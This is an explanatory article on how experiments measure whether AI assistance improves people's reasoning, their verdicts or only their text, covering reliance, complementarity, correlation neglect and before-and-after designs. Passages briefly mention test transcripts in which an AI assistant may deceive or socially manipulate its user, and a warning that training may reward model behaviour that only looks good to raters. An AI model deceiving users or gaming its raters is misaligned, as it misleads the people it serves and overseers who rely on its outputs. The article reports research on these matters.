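# Measuring whether AI tools improve human reasoning or only change the text people write

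## What it would mean for an AI tool to improve someone's reasoning

Many people now make judgements at work with help from AI. Doctors read suggested diagnoses, reviewers of scientific papers read comments on their draft reviews, and raters who check AI output for technology companies often have a second AI model to assist them. Researchers in human–AI interaction, a field between computer science and psychology, run experiments to find out whether such help improves people's judgements. This is hard to measure because both the help and the person's answer are usually text, so an answer may improve because the person thought better or because they passed on something the AI wrote.

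Suppose a reviewer for a scientific conference is judging a mathematical paper whose main theorem depends on Lemma 2, an intermediate result about a sequence of continuous functions (functions whose graphs have no jumps). The authors show that the functions' values approach a limit at every point and conclude that the limit function is also continuous, which does not follow. For example, the functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous on the interval from 0 to 1. Their values approach 0 at every point below 1 but stay at 1 when x is 1, so the limit function has a jump. The reviewer misses the error and drafts a report that calls the proof sound.

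The reviewer then reads an AI assistant's explanation of why the proof fails. One of its two criticisms is correct: Lemma 2 needs a stronger kind of convergence, and the powers of x are a counterexample. The other, that Lemma 5 divides by a quantity that could be zero, is false because the authors assumed on the first page that the quantity is positive. The reviewer hands in a changed report.

An editor who sees only the final report cannot always tell whether the assistant improved the reviewer's reasoning. The reviewer may have worked through the counterexample, seen why Lemma 2 fails and realised that the main theorem fails with it. Or the reviewer may have copied the point about Lemma 2 because it sounded competent, without being able to say what the stronger kind of convergence is. The reviewer may instead have copied the false point about Lemma 5, or only tidied the wording of a report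 that still calls the proof sound. Or the reviewer may have closed the assistant's window after a glance, reread the draft and made a few corrections they would have made anyway. A reviewer who understood the fault in Lemma 2 and one who copied the assistant's point about it may submit the same paragraph word for word.

### Text, verdict and reasoning

A study of this reviewer can measure the text, the verdict or the reasoning. The text is the report itself, including its clarity, detail and tone. The verdict is the answer the reviewer commits to, such as "the proof is invalid" or a score of 3 out of 10. The reasoning is what leads the reviewer to the verdict, including whatever the reviewer could use again on the next paper. An experimenter can't observe the reasoning directly and has to infer it from what the reviewer can do, for instance by asking whether the counterexample still works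 on the interval from 0 to one half. (It doesn't, because the values there shrink to 0 at every point and the jump disappears.) *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly distinguishes completing a task successfully from learning from it.

The text can change while the other two stay the same. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a tool that comments on reviewers' draft reviews in computational linguistics, including whether the criticisms are specific and whether authors could act on them. REVAS doesn't suggest content or scores, and it receives only the reviewer's text, not the submitted paper. A reviewer could use such a tool to write a much clearer report that is still wrong about Lemma 2.

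A verdict can also improve without any improvement in the reviewer's reasoning. For example, a reviewer might see that the assistant flagged a proof as broken and lower the score from 8 to 3 without changing the written comments. The new score is more accurate, but the reviewer knows no more about continuity than before.

A reviewer's reasoning can improve without any change in the text. Suppose the reviewer had distrusted Lemma 2 from the start, only because its proof looked too short, and had written "I am not convinced by Lemma 2" next to a low score. After reading the counterexample, the reviewer may leave both the sentence and the score in place, but now knows why the lemma fails and might recognise the same mistake elsewhere. A study that compares reports or scores would record no effect.

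A person's verdict can improve while their reasoning gets worse, or the reverse. A reviewer who adopts the false claim about Lemma 5 will correctly call the proof invalid, but for a false reason. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe a related case in which the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, so a person who notices the faulty explanation also rejects the correct answer. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The reviewer can check the powers of x in a minute, but can't use a remark that Lemma 2 "appears insufficiently rigorous" to verify the answer.

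### Reliance, rubber-stamping and ignoring

Most experiments on AI advice describe their results in terms of reliance. Reliance is something a person does, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) quotes a definition of reliance as "the actual action conducted". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

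Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as when the reviewer adopts the claim about Lemma 5. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

How often a person follows an AI is a poor guide to how well they use it, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring the two separately. Suppose an assistant makes 100 criticisms, of which 80 are correct. One reviewer accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, of which on average 64 are correct and 16 are wrong. Both follow the assistant 80 per cent of the time, but the second reviewer has shown no ability to tell good criticisms from bad ones.

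Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the term to cases in which the advice conflicts with the person's first answer, and the person either was wrong and follows a correct AI or was right and disregards an incorrect one. On that view, a reviewer who finds the fault in Lemma 2 and then reads the same point from the assistant has not relied on the assistant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) concludes that an experimenter therefore needs the person's answer both before and after the advice.

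Fok and Weld object to judging reliance on AI by outcomes. Suppose two loan applications have identical features and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether a person follows the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The loan example applies less well to a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on later events. Their alternative is also a weak test of reasoning, because a reviewer could pass it by adopting a very accurate assistant's verdicts without understanding any of them.

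Fok and Weld also show by calculation that two people can handle advice equally well and end up with very different accuracy. In their example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. The AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell exactly when it is right. Avery's accuracy with the AI is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. Both achieve complementarity (the person and the AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone), yet Blake still gets 45 per cent of the images wrong.

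Rubber-stamping means accepting AI output without checking it, whether the output is right or wrong. A reviewer who pastes in the correct point about Lemma 2 without reading it has rubber-stamped, but has not over-relied, because the point is correct. A reviewer who checks the claim about Lemma 5 carefully but accepts it because they missed the assumption on the first page has over-relied, even though they checked. Agreement looks the same whether or not the person checked, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations ask for a written reason when someone agrees with the AI as well as when someone disagrees, and that they audit a sample of the agreements.

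Ignoring AI output means receiving it but deciding as if it had not been given. Unlike under-reliance, ignoring does not depend on the quality of the advice, and a person who ignores bad advice may do very well. The table applies the outcome-based definitions to the reviewer, one criticism at a time.

| What the reviewer did | Correct criticism of Lemma 2 | False criticism of Lemma 5 | Reasoning |
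|---|---|---|---|
| Checked both, reported the fault in Lemma 2 and understood it | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate reliance | Better |
| Copied only the point about Lemma 2, unchecked | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate reliance | Unchanged |
| Copied only the point about Lemma 5, unchecked | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Unchanged or worse |
| Read both, dismissed both and reworded the old report | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance | Unchanged |
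| Ignored the explanation | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance | Unchanged |

Counting correct final answers doesn't distinguish understanding from lucky copying, or rejecting advice after considering it from ignoring it. Raees and Papangelis use a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Copying would fail that definition, but a count of final answers can't show whether a person meets it.

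### Ground truth, control groups and blind grading

To score a verdict, an experimenter needs ground truth, the answer that counts as correct. For Lemma 2, a counterexample provides it. An experimenter can also establish ground truth in advance with a planted flaw, a known error added to the material under review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did something similar when it prepared an AI reviewing system for its 2026 conference. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the tests included papers made specially to check whether the system could find mathematical or logical errors.

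Elsewhere, ground truth rests on somebody's judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people who check facts in AI-written sentences, treated the labels assigned by a group of high-quality raters as correct. When a participant disagrees with such a label, the label may be wrong. Ferrario and colleagues also observe that ground truth is missing at the moment of decision, and that nobody would need the AI's advice if it were available. Even with better labels, scores for reliance and accuracy describe past performance on test cases, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether to believe the assistant about the paper under review.

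The reviewer in the example might have found the fault on a second reading without help. A control group, which does the same task without the AI, shows how often that happens. Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the AI. If reviewers chose for themselves, those who chose the assistant might have more time or more doubts about the paper, and the comparison would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the assistant. In blind grading, the graders do not know which answers came from people who had help, so their opinion of AI cannot affect the marks.

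In its 2026 experiment on AI-assisted reviewing, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, randomly assigns participating reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper: no assistance, open-ended access to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), or the same kind of access with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. This is a sound way to test whether access to the model changes the quality of reviews. But the area chairs are assessing the written review, so a paragraph copied from the model could earn the same mark as one the reviewer understood. The organisers also log every exchange with the model, which could reveal direct copying but not what a reviewer understood.

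### Who needs the distinction

A conference considering AI feedback for reviewers has to decide what the feedback is for. Authors benefit from clearer comments even if the reviewer learned nothing, so evidence that a tool improves the wording of reviews may be enough to justify using it for that purpose. If the aim is to keep false theorems out of the proceedings, the conference needs evidence about whether reviewers' verdicts are correct. Ratings of the text could then be misleading, since a clear report that calls a false lemma sound may persuade more readers than a muddled one.

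In 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran a randomized study in which it gave reviewers AI feedback and let them decide how to use it (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*). ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with a language model to also submit their original, self-written assessment, and treats a substantial mismatch between the two as misrepresentation. The policy allows AI to change the text of a review but tries to stop it from changing the reviewer's judgement. Read literally, it would also apply to a reviewer who honestly changed their verdict after learning from the assistant that a lemma in the paper was false.

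Patients need the right diagnosis, so a hospital's first concern is whether the doctor's conclusion is correct. How the doctor reached it matters most when the AI is wrong, because a doctor who accepts its output without checking will pass on the error. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. The last requires that the software be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, provides that people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the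 output, and to override it. These rules address the software's purpose and what overseers are able to do, but they don't establish whether doctors actually review the basis of a recommendation. That has to be tested in experiments that measure more than the number of correct diagnoses.

Developers of AI systems depend more directly on human judgement. Common training methods reward a model for output that human raters prefer, and Jain and colleagues warn that when raters can no longer evaluate the output reliably, training may reward behaviour that only looks good. One proposed remedy is to give the raters an AI assistant. But if the raters simply accept what the assistant tells them, their ratings add no information to its opinion, and developers train the next model on its mistakes as if they were human judgements.

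The same concern applies to the staff who approve AI-written code and experiments inside the companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose that independent auditors examine the responsible staff, without AI assistance, much as a committee examines a doctoral candidate. The staff would have to show that they thoroughly understand a contribution's design and behaviour, but would not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. If they failed, work on that contribution would stop until they corrected the failure.

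## Comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together

The basic experiment on AI help measures accuracy three times: for people working without the AI, for the AI working without people, and for people who have the AI's help. If A stands for the share of answers that are correct, the two standards by which researchers judge the result are:

- Augmentation: A(person with AI) > A(person alone)
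- Complementarity: A(person with AI) > the higher of A(person alone) and A(AI alone)

Any pair that achieves complementarity also achieves augmentation, but a pair can achieve augmentation without complementarity. When researchers measure error instead of accuracy, such as the gap between an estimated house price and the true one, complementarity requires the pair's error to be lower than both the person's error alone and the AI's error alone.

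ChatBench, an experiment with online workers, is a case of augmentation without complementarity. The workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from one of two language models. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,199 of these pairs of answers in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Across both groups, the workers got 61.2 per cent right alone. Those who then saw responses from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 85.1 per cent right, a gain of more than 20 points, but GPT-4o by itself got 88.4 per cent right. With Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model, the assisted workers scored 79.5 per cent and the model alone 78.7, a difference that chance could easily produce.

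Augmentation, where people do better with the tool than without it, matters to someone deciding whether to give workers the tool. Complementarity, where people with the tool also do better than the AI alone, matters to someone deciding whether to keep the workers. Neither measures reasoning, because a worker who accepted every GPT-4o answer without thinking would have scored about 88 per cent, higher than the workers who sometimes used their own judgement.

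### How much room there is for a gain

A pair can beat both of its members only if they make different mistakes. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) measures the room for improvement as "complementarity potential", the total error of the better member, which is the most the pair could still remove. It has two parts. The pair could remove the inherent part by taking the weaker member's answer wherever that answer is better. The collaborative part is the error that would remain. Suppose the AI is the better member, and h and a are the person's and the AI's errors on one case. The inherent part is then the average of max(0, a − h) over all cases, and the collaborative part is the average of min(h, a). On each case, the two terms add up to a.

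In their example, the AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The potential for improvement is the AI's 13 errors. The person alone could have solved 8 of these, which are the inherent part, and the other 5 are the collaborative part. Suppose the pair then makes 9 errors, so it realises 4 of the 13. It used the person's correct answer on 3 cases and solved 3 that neither could solve alone, but it got 2 wrong that the AI alone would have got right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract those 2 from the 3 that neither could solve alone, so the collaborative gain is only 1.

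The researchers applied the measure in two online experiments, in which participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. In the first, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. Everyone saw the address, size and number of rooms, which the AI also had, and randomly chosen participants also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have. In the second, 144 participants named the objects in 15 distorted pictures. Half of the experiment used an ordinary image classifier, and the other half used one the researchers had trained to do well on pictures people find hard.

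| Condition | Person's error alone | AI's error alone | Error together | Inherent potential | Share of it realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, no photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 | $42,995 | 34% |
| Houses, with photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 | $61,970 | 45% |
| Pictures, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 6.4 points | 58% |
| Pictures, AI trained to complement people | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 24.8 points | 89% |

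The pair was clearly better than the AI with the photograph, but without it the pair's advantage could have been chance, so the participants were adding something the AI did not know. The picture experiment produced complementarity with both classifiers, but the gain was much larger with the one whose mistakes differed more from people's. This complementary classifier made more errors than the ordinary one over the full set of test pictures (33.75 per cent against 26.66). The table does not show this difference because the researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two classifiers would score the same.

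The collaborative part of the result was negative in all four conditions. Participants lost more by departing from good AI answers than they gained by finding answers better than either the person or the AI had reached alone. Any new insight from working with the AI should have appeared in this part of the result, but the gains came from combining the person's existing knowledge with the AI's.

### What 106 experiments found

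Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a meta-analysis of such experiments. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to TUN's *New MIT Study Uncovers When Human-AI Collaborations Outperform Solo Efforts*. Pairs of people and AI often did better than people alone. But on average they "performed significantly worse than the best of humans or AI alone", according to the paper as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI and Humans*. Malone called this the most surprising finding.

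Pairs of a person and an AI did significantly worse on decision tasks than the better of the two working alone, while MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, reports much promise in creative tasks. The researchers attribute this promise to the fact that many documents need both some knowledge that only the person has and a good deal of routine text that the AI can fill in. If so, a pair can produce a better document than either could alone, even though the person already knew everything they contributed. The advantage in creative work is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

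All of these experiments came out before GPT-4o and the models that followed it. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that generative AI lets people repeatedly draft, edit and rework, which might suit them better than receiving a single recommendation. But a stronger model is also harder for the pair to beat. The workers who used GPT-4o in ChatBench improved a lot but still fell short of complementarity.

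### Complementarity without better reasoning

A simple rule can combine a person's answers with an AI's into a set that is better than either, even if the two never interact. Suppose a conference has 100 proofs to check. The AI judges 80 correctly and a reviewer judges 70 correctly. The AI marks 20 of its verdicts as low-confidence, and only 5 of those are right, while the reviewer is right on 14 of the same 20 proofs. If an editor uses the reviewer's verdicts on those 20 and the AI's on the other 80, where the AI gets 75 right, the combined set has 89 correct verdicts. That is more than either got alone, although the reviewer never saw the AI's verdicts and learned nothing about proofs.

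Averaging works similarly for numerical estimates. If a person values a $600,000 house at $500,000 and the AI values it at $700,000, the average is exactly right, although neither estimate has changed.

Combining separate judgements by a rule in this way is called hybridization, and Jain and colleagues used it to reach complementarity in fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, tested whether it works on a wider range of tasks. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions ranged from factual searches and long documents to transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. More than 400 people recruited online also answered, with at least three answering each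 question. The researchers dropped one source on which the model was almost perfect, used 40 per cent of the remaining questions to tune their routing rules, and tested the rules on the other 952.

On those 952 questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3 per cent. Its gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions, and the researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

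On 8.9 per cent of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so perfect routing could have added about nine percentage points, more than the rules achieved. The rules relied on stated confidence, but the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Confidence also did not reveal some of the people's strengths. In one set of transcripts, they were better at noticing when an assistant was socially manipulating its user, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

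Xu and colleagues then tried two forms of assistance on the questions about which the model was least confident. In top-2 assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy was 38.3 per cent with this help and 28.4 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 37.7 per cent. The 0.6-point lead over the model nominally counts as complementarity, but most of the improvement came from people adopting correct answers, and they showed little ability to catch wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

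The other form of assistance, subtask delegation, left less of the final answer to the person. The model divided each question into about nine smaller ones on average, answered them, and sent people those on which its confidence fell below 0.8. It then combined all the parts into a final answer. Accuracy rose on some kinds of question, for example from 45 to 55 per cent on factual searches and from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent on questions about long texts, but it fell to zero on the deception transcripts. For a conversation about gardening, the model sent people questions about the gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Across all 122 questions, the majority answer was right 29.5 per cent of the time with delegation and 35.2 per cent without it. Since the model wrote the final answer, even the gains show only that people contributed useful parts of it.

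The instructions in this study let baseline participants use the internet and other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI exclusively. Some of the difference between "alone" and "assisted" is therefore a difference between two kinds of AI help.

### Counting shared evidence twice

If people weighed all the evidence correctly, extra information could never make them less accurate on average. One mistake they make is to treat the AI's opinion as independent when it rests partly on evidence they already have. Economists call this correlation neglect, and it can make the pair less accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

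Suppose a reviewer and an AI assistant judge a large number of proofs, half of them valid. Each proof has two clues to its validity, one right 70 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. For half of the proofs, the reviewer has both clues and the assistant has only the weaker one. For the rest, the roles are reversed. Whoever has both should follow the stronger clue when the clues conflict, and will be right 80 per cent of the time, while whoever has only the weaker clue will be right 70 per cent of the time. The reviewer and the assistant therefore each score 75 per cent alone over all the proofs.

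Now the assistant tells the reviewer which way it leans and how strongly, and the reviewer combines this with their own view as if the two were based on separate evidence. Both have the weaker clue, so the reviewer counts it twice. A clue that is right 70 per cent of the time gives odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, in favour of its verdict, while the stronger clue gives odds of 4 to 1. The stronger clue should therefore decide the verdict when the two disagree, but counting the weaker clue twice multiplies its odds to about 5.4 to 1, enough to outweigh the stronger one. As a result, the reviewer follows the weaker clue on every paper and is right only 70 per cent of the time, five points below what either would have scored alone. Had the reviewer allowed for the overlap, the pair would have reached 80 per cent.

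Kong and colleagues, most of them at MIT, work out the general conditions for this kind of harm. In their model the person and the AI each hold a number of cues, and each adds its cues up into a score. The sign of the score gives the verdict and its size the strength of the evidence. Three quantities describe the situation: the person's capability τ_H and the AI's capability τ_A, which measure how much evidence each has, and the overlap λ, which is the share of the AI's cues that the person already holds. A person who ignores the overlap adds the AI's score to their own after multiplying it by β, the weight they give the AI. Alone, the person is right with probability Φ(√(τ_H/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the AI, the probability is Φ(r), where

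r = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)).

The last term under the root is the loss from double counting. If the person gives the AI full weight (β = 1), its help makes them less accurate whenever τ_A is below (2λ − 1)τ_H. For example, a person who already holds 90 per cent of the AI's cues benefits only if the AI has more than 80 per cent as much evidence as they do. Under the formula, with the same overlap and full weight on the AI, someone who is right 84 per cent of the time alone never loses more than about one percentage point of accuracy.

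In this model, someone who ignores the overlap entirely can do worse than the better member of the pair but never worse than both. The reviewer in the example did worse than both because the better-informed member changed from paper to paper, whereas the model keeps the overlap fixed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier model by the same researchers in which very high overlap does more harm. As the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone, and the pair is never best. Near the switch, the person and the AI are about equally good, which implies that the pair is worse than either alone.

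Kong and colleagues fitted their model to the ChatBench data and found that double counting was a small problem. They estimate that workers already had only about 7 per cent of GPT-4o's cues and 13 per cent of Llama's, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored this overlap completely. The larger problem was that workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70 per cent of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92 per cent of the time raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent, still below GPT-4o's own score.

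The same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for workers paired with Llama. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question, while the workers could also read Llama's response. Kong and colleagues infer that reading the response and judging its reasoning helped more than better-calibrated trust. This is among the few signs in these comparisons that people evaluated the content of advice, but it is indirect because nobody asked the workers why they accepted or rejected an answer.

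Overlap may matter more when people and AI learn from the same material, or when a person explains their view to a chatbot before asking for its opinion. Bennouna told reporters that an AI repeating what someone already thinks acts as an echo chamber, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026). Sky News Arabia, drawing on MIT's announcement of the research, describes a hypothetical radiologist who reaches a wrong diagnosis, treats the AI's agreement as an independent check and looks no further. A comparison of accuracy would show no harm because the diagnosis hasn't changed, even though the radiologist is now more confident in a mistake.

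### Making the comparison fair

Participants differ in skill and cases differ in difficulty, and an experiment samples only some of each. An analysis has to account for both kinds of variation if its results are to apply to other people and other cases. Researchers usually use a mixed-effects model, which treats the chance of a correct answer (on a suitable scale) as the sum of the effect of the condition, a random effect for the person and a random effect for the case. Without the random effect for the case, they can mistake a result driven by a few unusually easy or hard cases for a general one.

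In their picture experiment, Hemmer and colleagues tested the participants' average error against the AI's error of 26.7 per cent, which they treated as an exact figure. The AI made 4 mistakes on 15 pictures, a result compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 11 to 52 per cent. The person and AI together worked on the same 15 pictures, so the comparison with the AI is fair for those pictures, but recruiting more participants would not show whether it holds for other pictures.

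Results can be ambiguous even when the statistical model includes effects for people and cases. Xu and colleagues compared the AI with three hybrid systems on their 122 hard questions. The AI's accuracy was 37.7 per cent, and the most accurate hybrid reached 39.7 per cent on individual responses. In their mixed-effects model of individual responses, all three hybrids were significantly better than the AI. When they analysed majority votes, so that each question counted once, none of the differences was significant. The individual data repeat the AI's single verdict on each question up to three times, once for each human response, which may have made the first result look more certain than it was.

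Comparing the pair with whichever member scored higher also tends to understate the pair's advantage, because the higher of two test scores is more likely to have been raised by luck. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 70 per cent of the time in the long run, and an experimenter tests each on a separate sample of 100 cases. The higher score will average between 72 and 73 per cent. A pair with a true accuracy of 71 per cent would have achieved complementarity, but on average it would score below that figure. An experimenter can avoid this by using one set of cases to find out which member is better and another to compare the pair with that member, or by requiring the pair to beat each member in a separate test.

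The same luck can inflate the pair's score when researchers try several ways of combining the answers and report the best. Xu and colleagues' 69.3 per cent is the highest test score among three routing rules, but the choice of rule made little difference here, since the lowest score was 69.2 per cent.

Studies should also compare one assisted person with one unassisted person, not with a group. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. On the hard questions that Xu and colleagues used, top-2 assistance appears to add 9.9 percentage points for individuals (from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent) but only 3.3 for majorities (from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent). Comparing one assisted person with an unassisted majority would therefore hide most of the benefit to an individual.

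Outside the laboratory, researchers may be unable to assign all three conditions freely. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) offers a statistical framework for comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone. The framework applies to both experiments and observational data, and it makes few assumptions about how the decisions are made.

### Whether complementarity is a good goal

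Even well-measured complementarity may not be worth having. Ferrario and colleagues object that it is a relative standard, which a poor decision-maker and a poor AI can meet by doing slightly less badly together, as Blake and the AI did in Fok and Weld's image example. A doctor and an AI can also do better together on average but worse than the doctor alone for one group of patients. And a gain of a tenth of a point counts as complementarity just as a gain of twenty points does, however much of the person's time it took.

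They also object that complementarity, like any score that needs ground truth, describes only past cases, and that nothing guarantees it will last when the developer updates the AI or people's habits change. They add that the theory behind it explains why it might help for the person and the AI to have different information or abilities, but not how a person reconciles two conflicting answers.

Ferrario and colleagues nevertheless want to keep complementarity in a smaller role. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a record of complementarity is one piece of evidence that a particular way of working with AI is reliable for a particular task. Other evidence includes whether it still works after updates, whether the people involved are competent and whether the task measures the right thing. This would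 help a patient or a manager who must decide whether to accept a conclusion they can't check. They also propose that researchers aim for efficient complementarity, in which the gain in accuracy justifies the time, training and attention it requires.

The reply answers the complaint that complementarity is too narrow to be the only standard, but it concerns the process as a whole. The editor who sends 20 uncertain proofs to a reviewer and accepts the AI's verdict on the other 80 may have a very reliable process. The people who submitted the proofs would then have good grounds to accept the decisions, even though the reviewer understands continuity no better than before.

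## Recording the person's answer before and after the advice

Average accuracy with and without an AI doesn't show which answers the advice changed. If a reviewer judges 80 per cent of proofs correctly with an assistant, some of those verdicts may come from the assistant, while the reviewer might have reached the rest without it. Experimenters can separate the two by asking for an answer to each case both before and after the advice, which is called a sequential design. In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the case and the person answers only once.

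### One trial, step by step

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical sequential trial. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. The question about the highlighted features checked that participants had read the advice, since an unchanged answer could otherwise mean they hadn't. Passing this check does not show that they thought about whether the advice was right.

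Researchers took this arrangement from psychology experiments on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" offers an opinion. Hemmer and colleagues' experiments with houses and distorted pictures followed the same pattern. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and colleagues describe a variant in which participants judge all 20 criminal defendants alone before judging them again with the AI's advice.

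People sometimes correct a mistake just by looking at a case again, so the control group in a sequential design should also answer twice, but without advice.

### How a first answer changes the use of advice

A concurrent design can't show whether advice changed a person's answer. If a reviewer sees the assistant's verdict along with the paper and also calls the proof invalid, the reviewer may have followed the assistant or reached the same verdict independently. An experimenter can still estimate the advice's average effect on accuracy by comparing randomly assigned groups with and without it. But Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that it makes a major ethical difference whether the advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. A sequential design can distinguish these cases because it records an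 answer before the advice. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI.

The concurrent design is closer to the way many people encounter AI advice. Search engines show AI summaries by default, and workplace software may display a recommendation before users have formed a view, as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes.

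Committing to an answer can change how a person uses the advice that follows. A person who has already worked on the case may find it easier to spot a mistake in the advice. They may also anchor on their first answer, staying close to it and rejecting good advice as well as bad. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and suspect that anchoring kept their participants from accepting more of the correct advice.

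Evidence from online shopping suggests that it matters when people see the AI's output. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when the summaries came first and were negative. People who had already read the customers' own reviews often made no revision after seeing the summary. Fogliato and colleagues tested the two designs more directly in an experiment on predicting re-arrest, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. One group saw the AI's recommendation with each question, and the other answered before seeing it and then revised. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy, false positive rates or false negative rates.

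One experiment with online participants can't settle the matter for professionals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes an interface that hides the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this step reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first estimate.

Sequential experiments therefore measure people who have already committed to an answer, and may understate how readily people follow advice they see straight away. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead fitting a model to data from people who worked without AI, then using it to estimate what each participant in a concurrent experiment would have answered alone. They note that this too would only approximate real behaviour.

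### Two ratios

With both answers on record, Schemmer and colleagues measure how people handle right and wrong advice separately:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the right answer.

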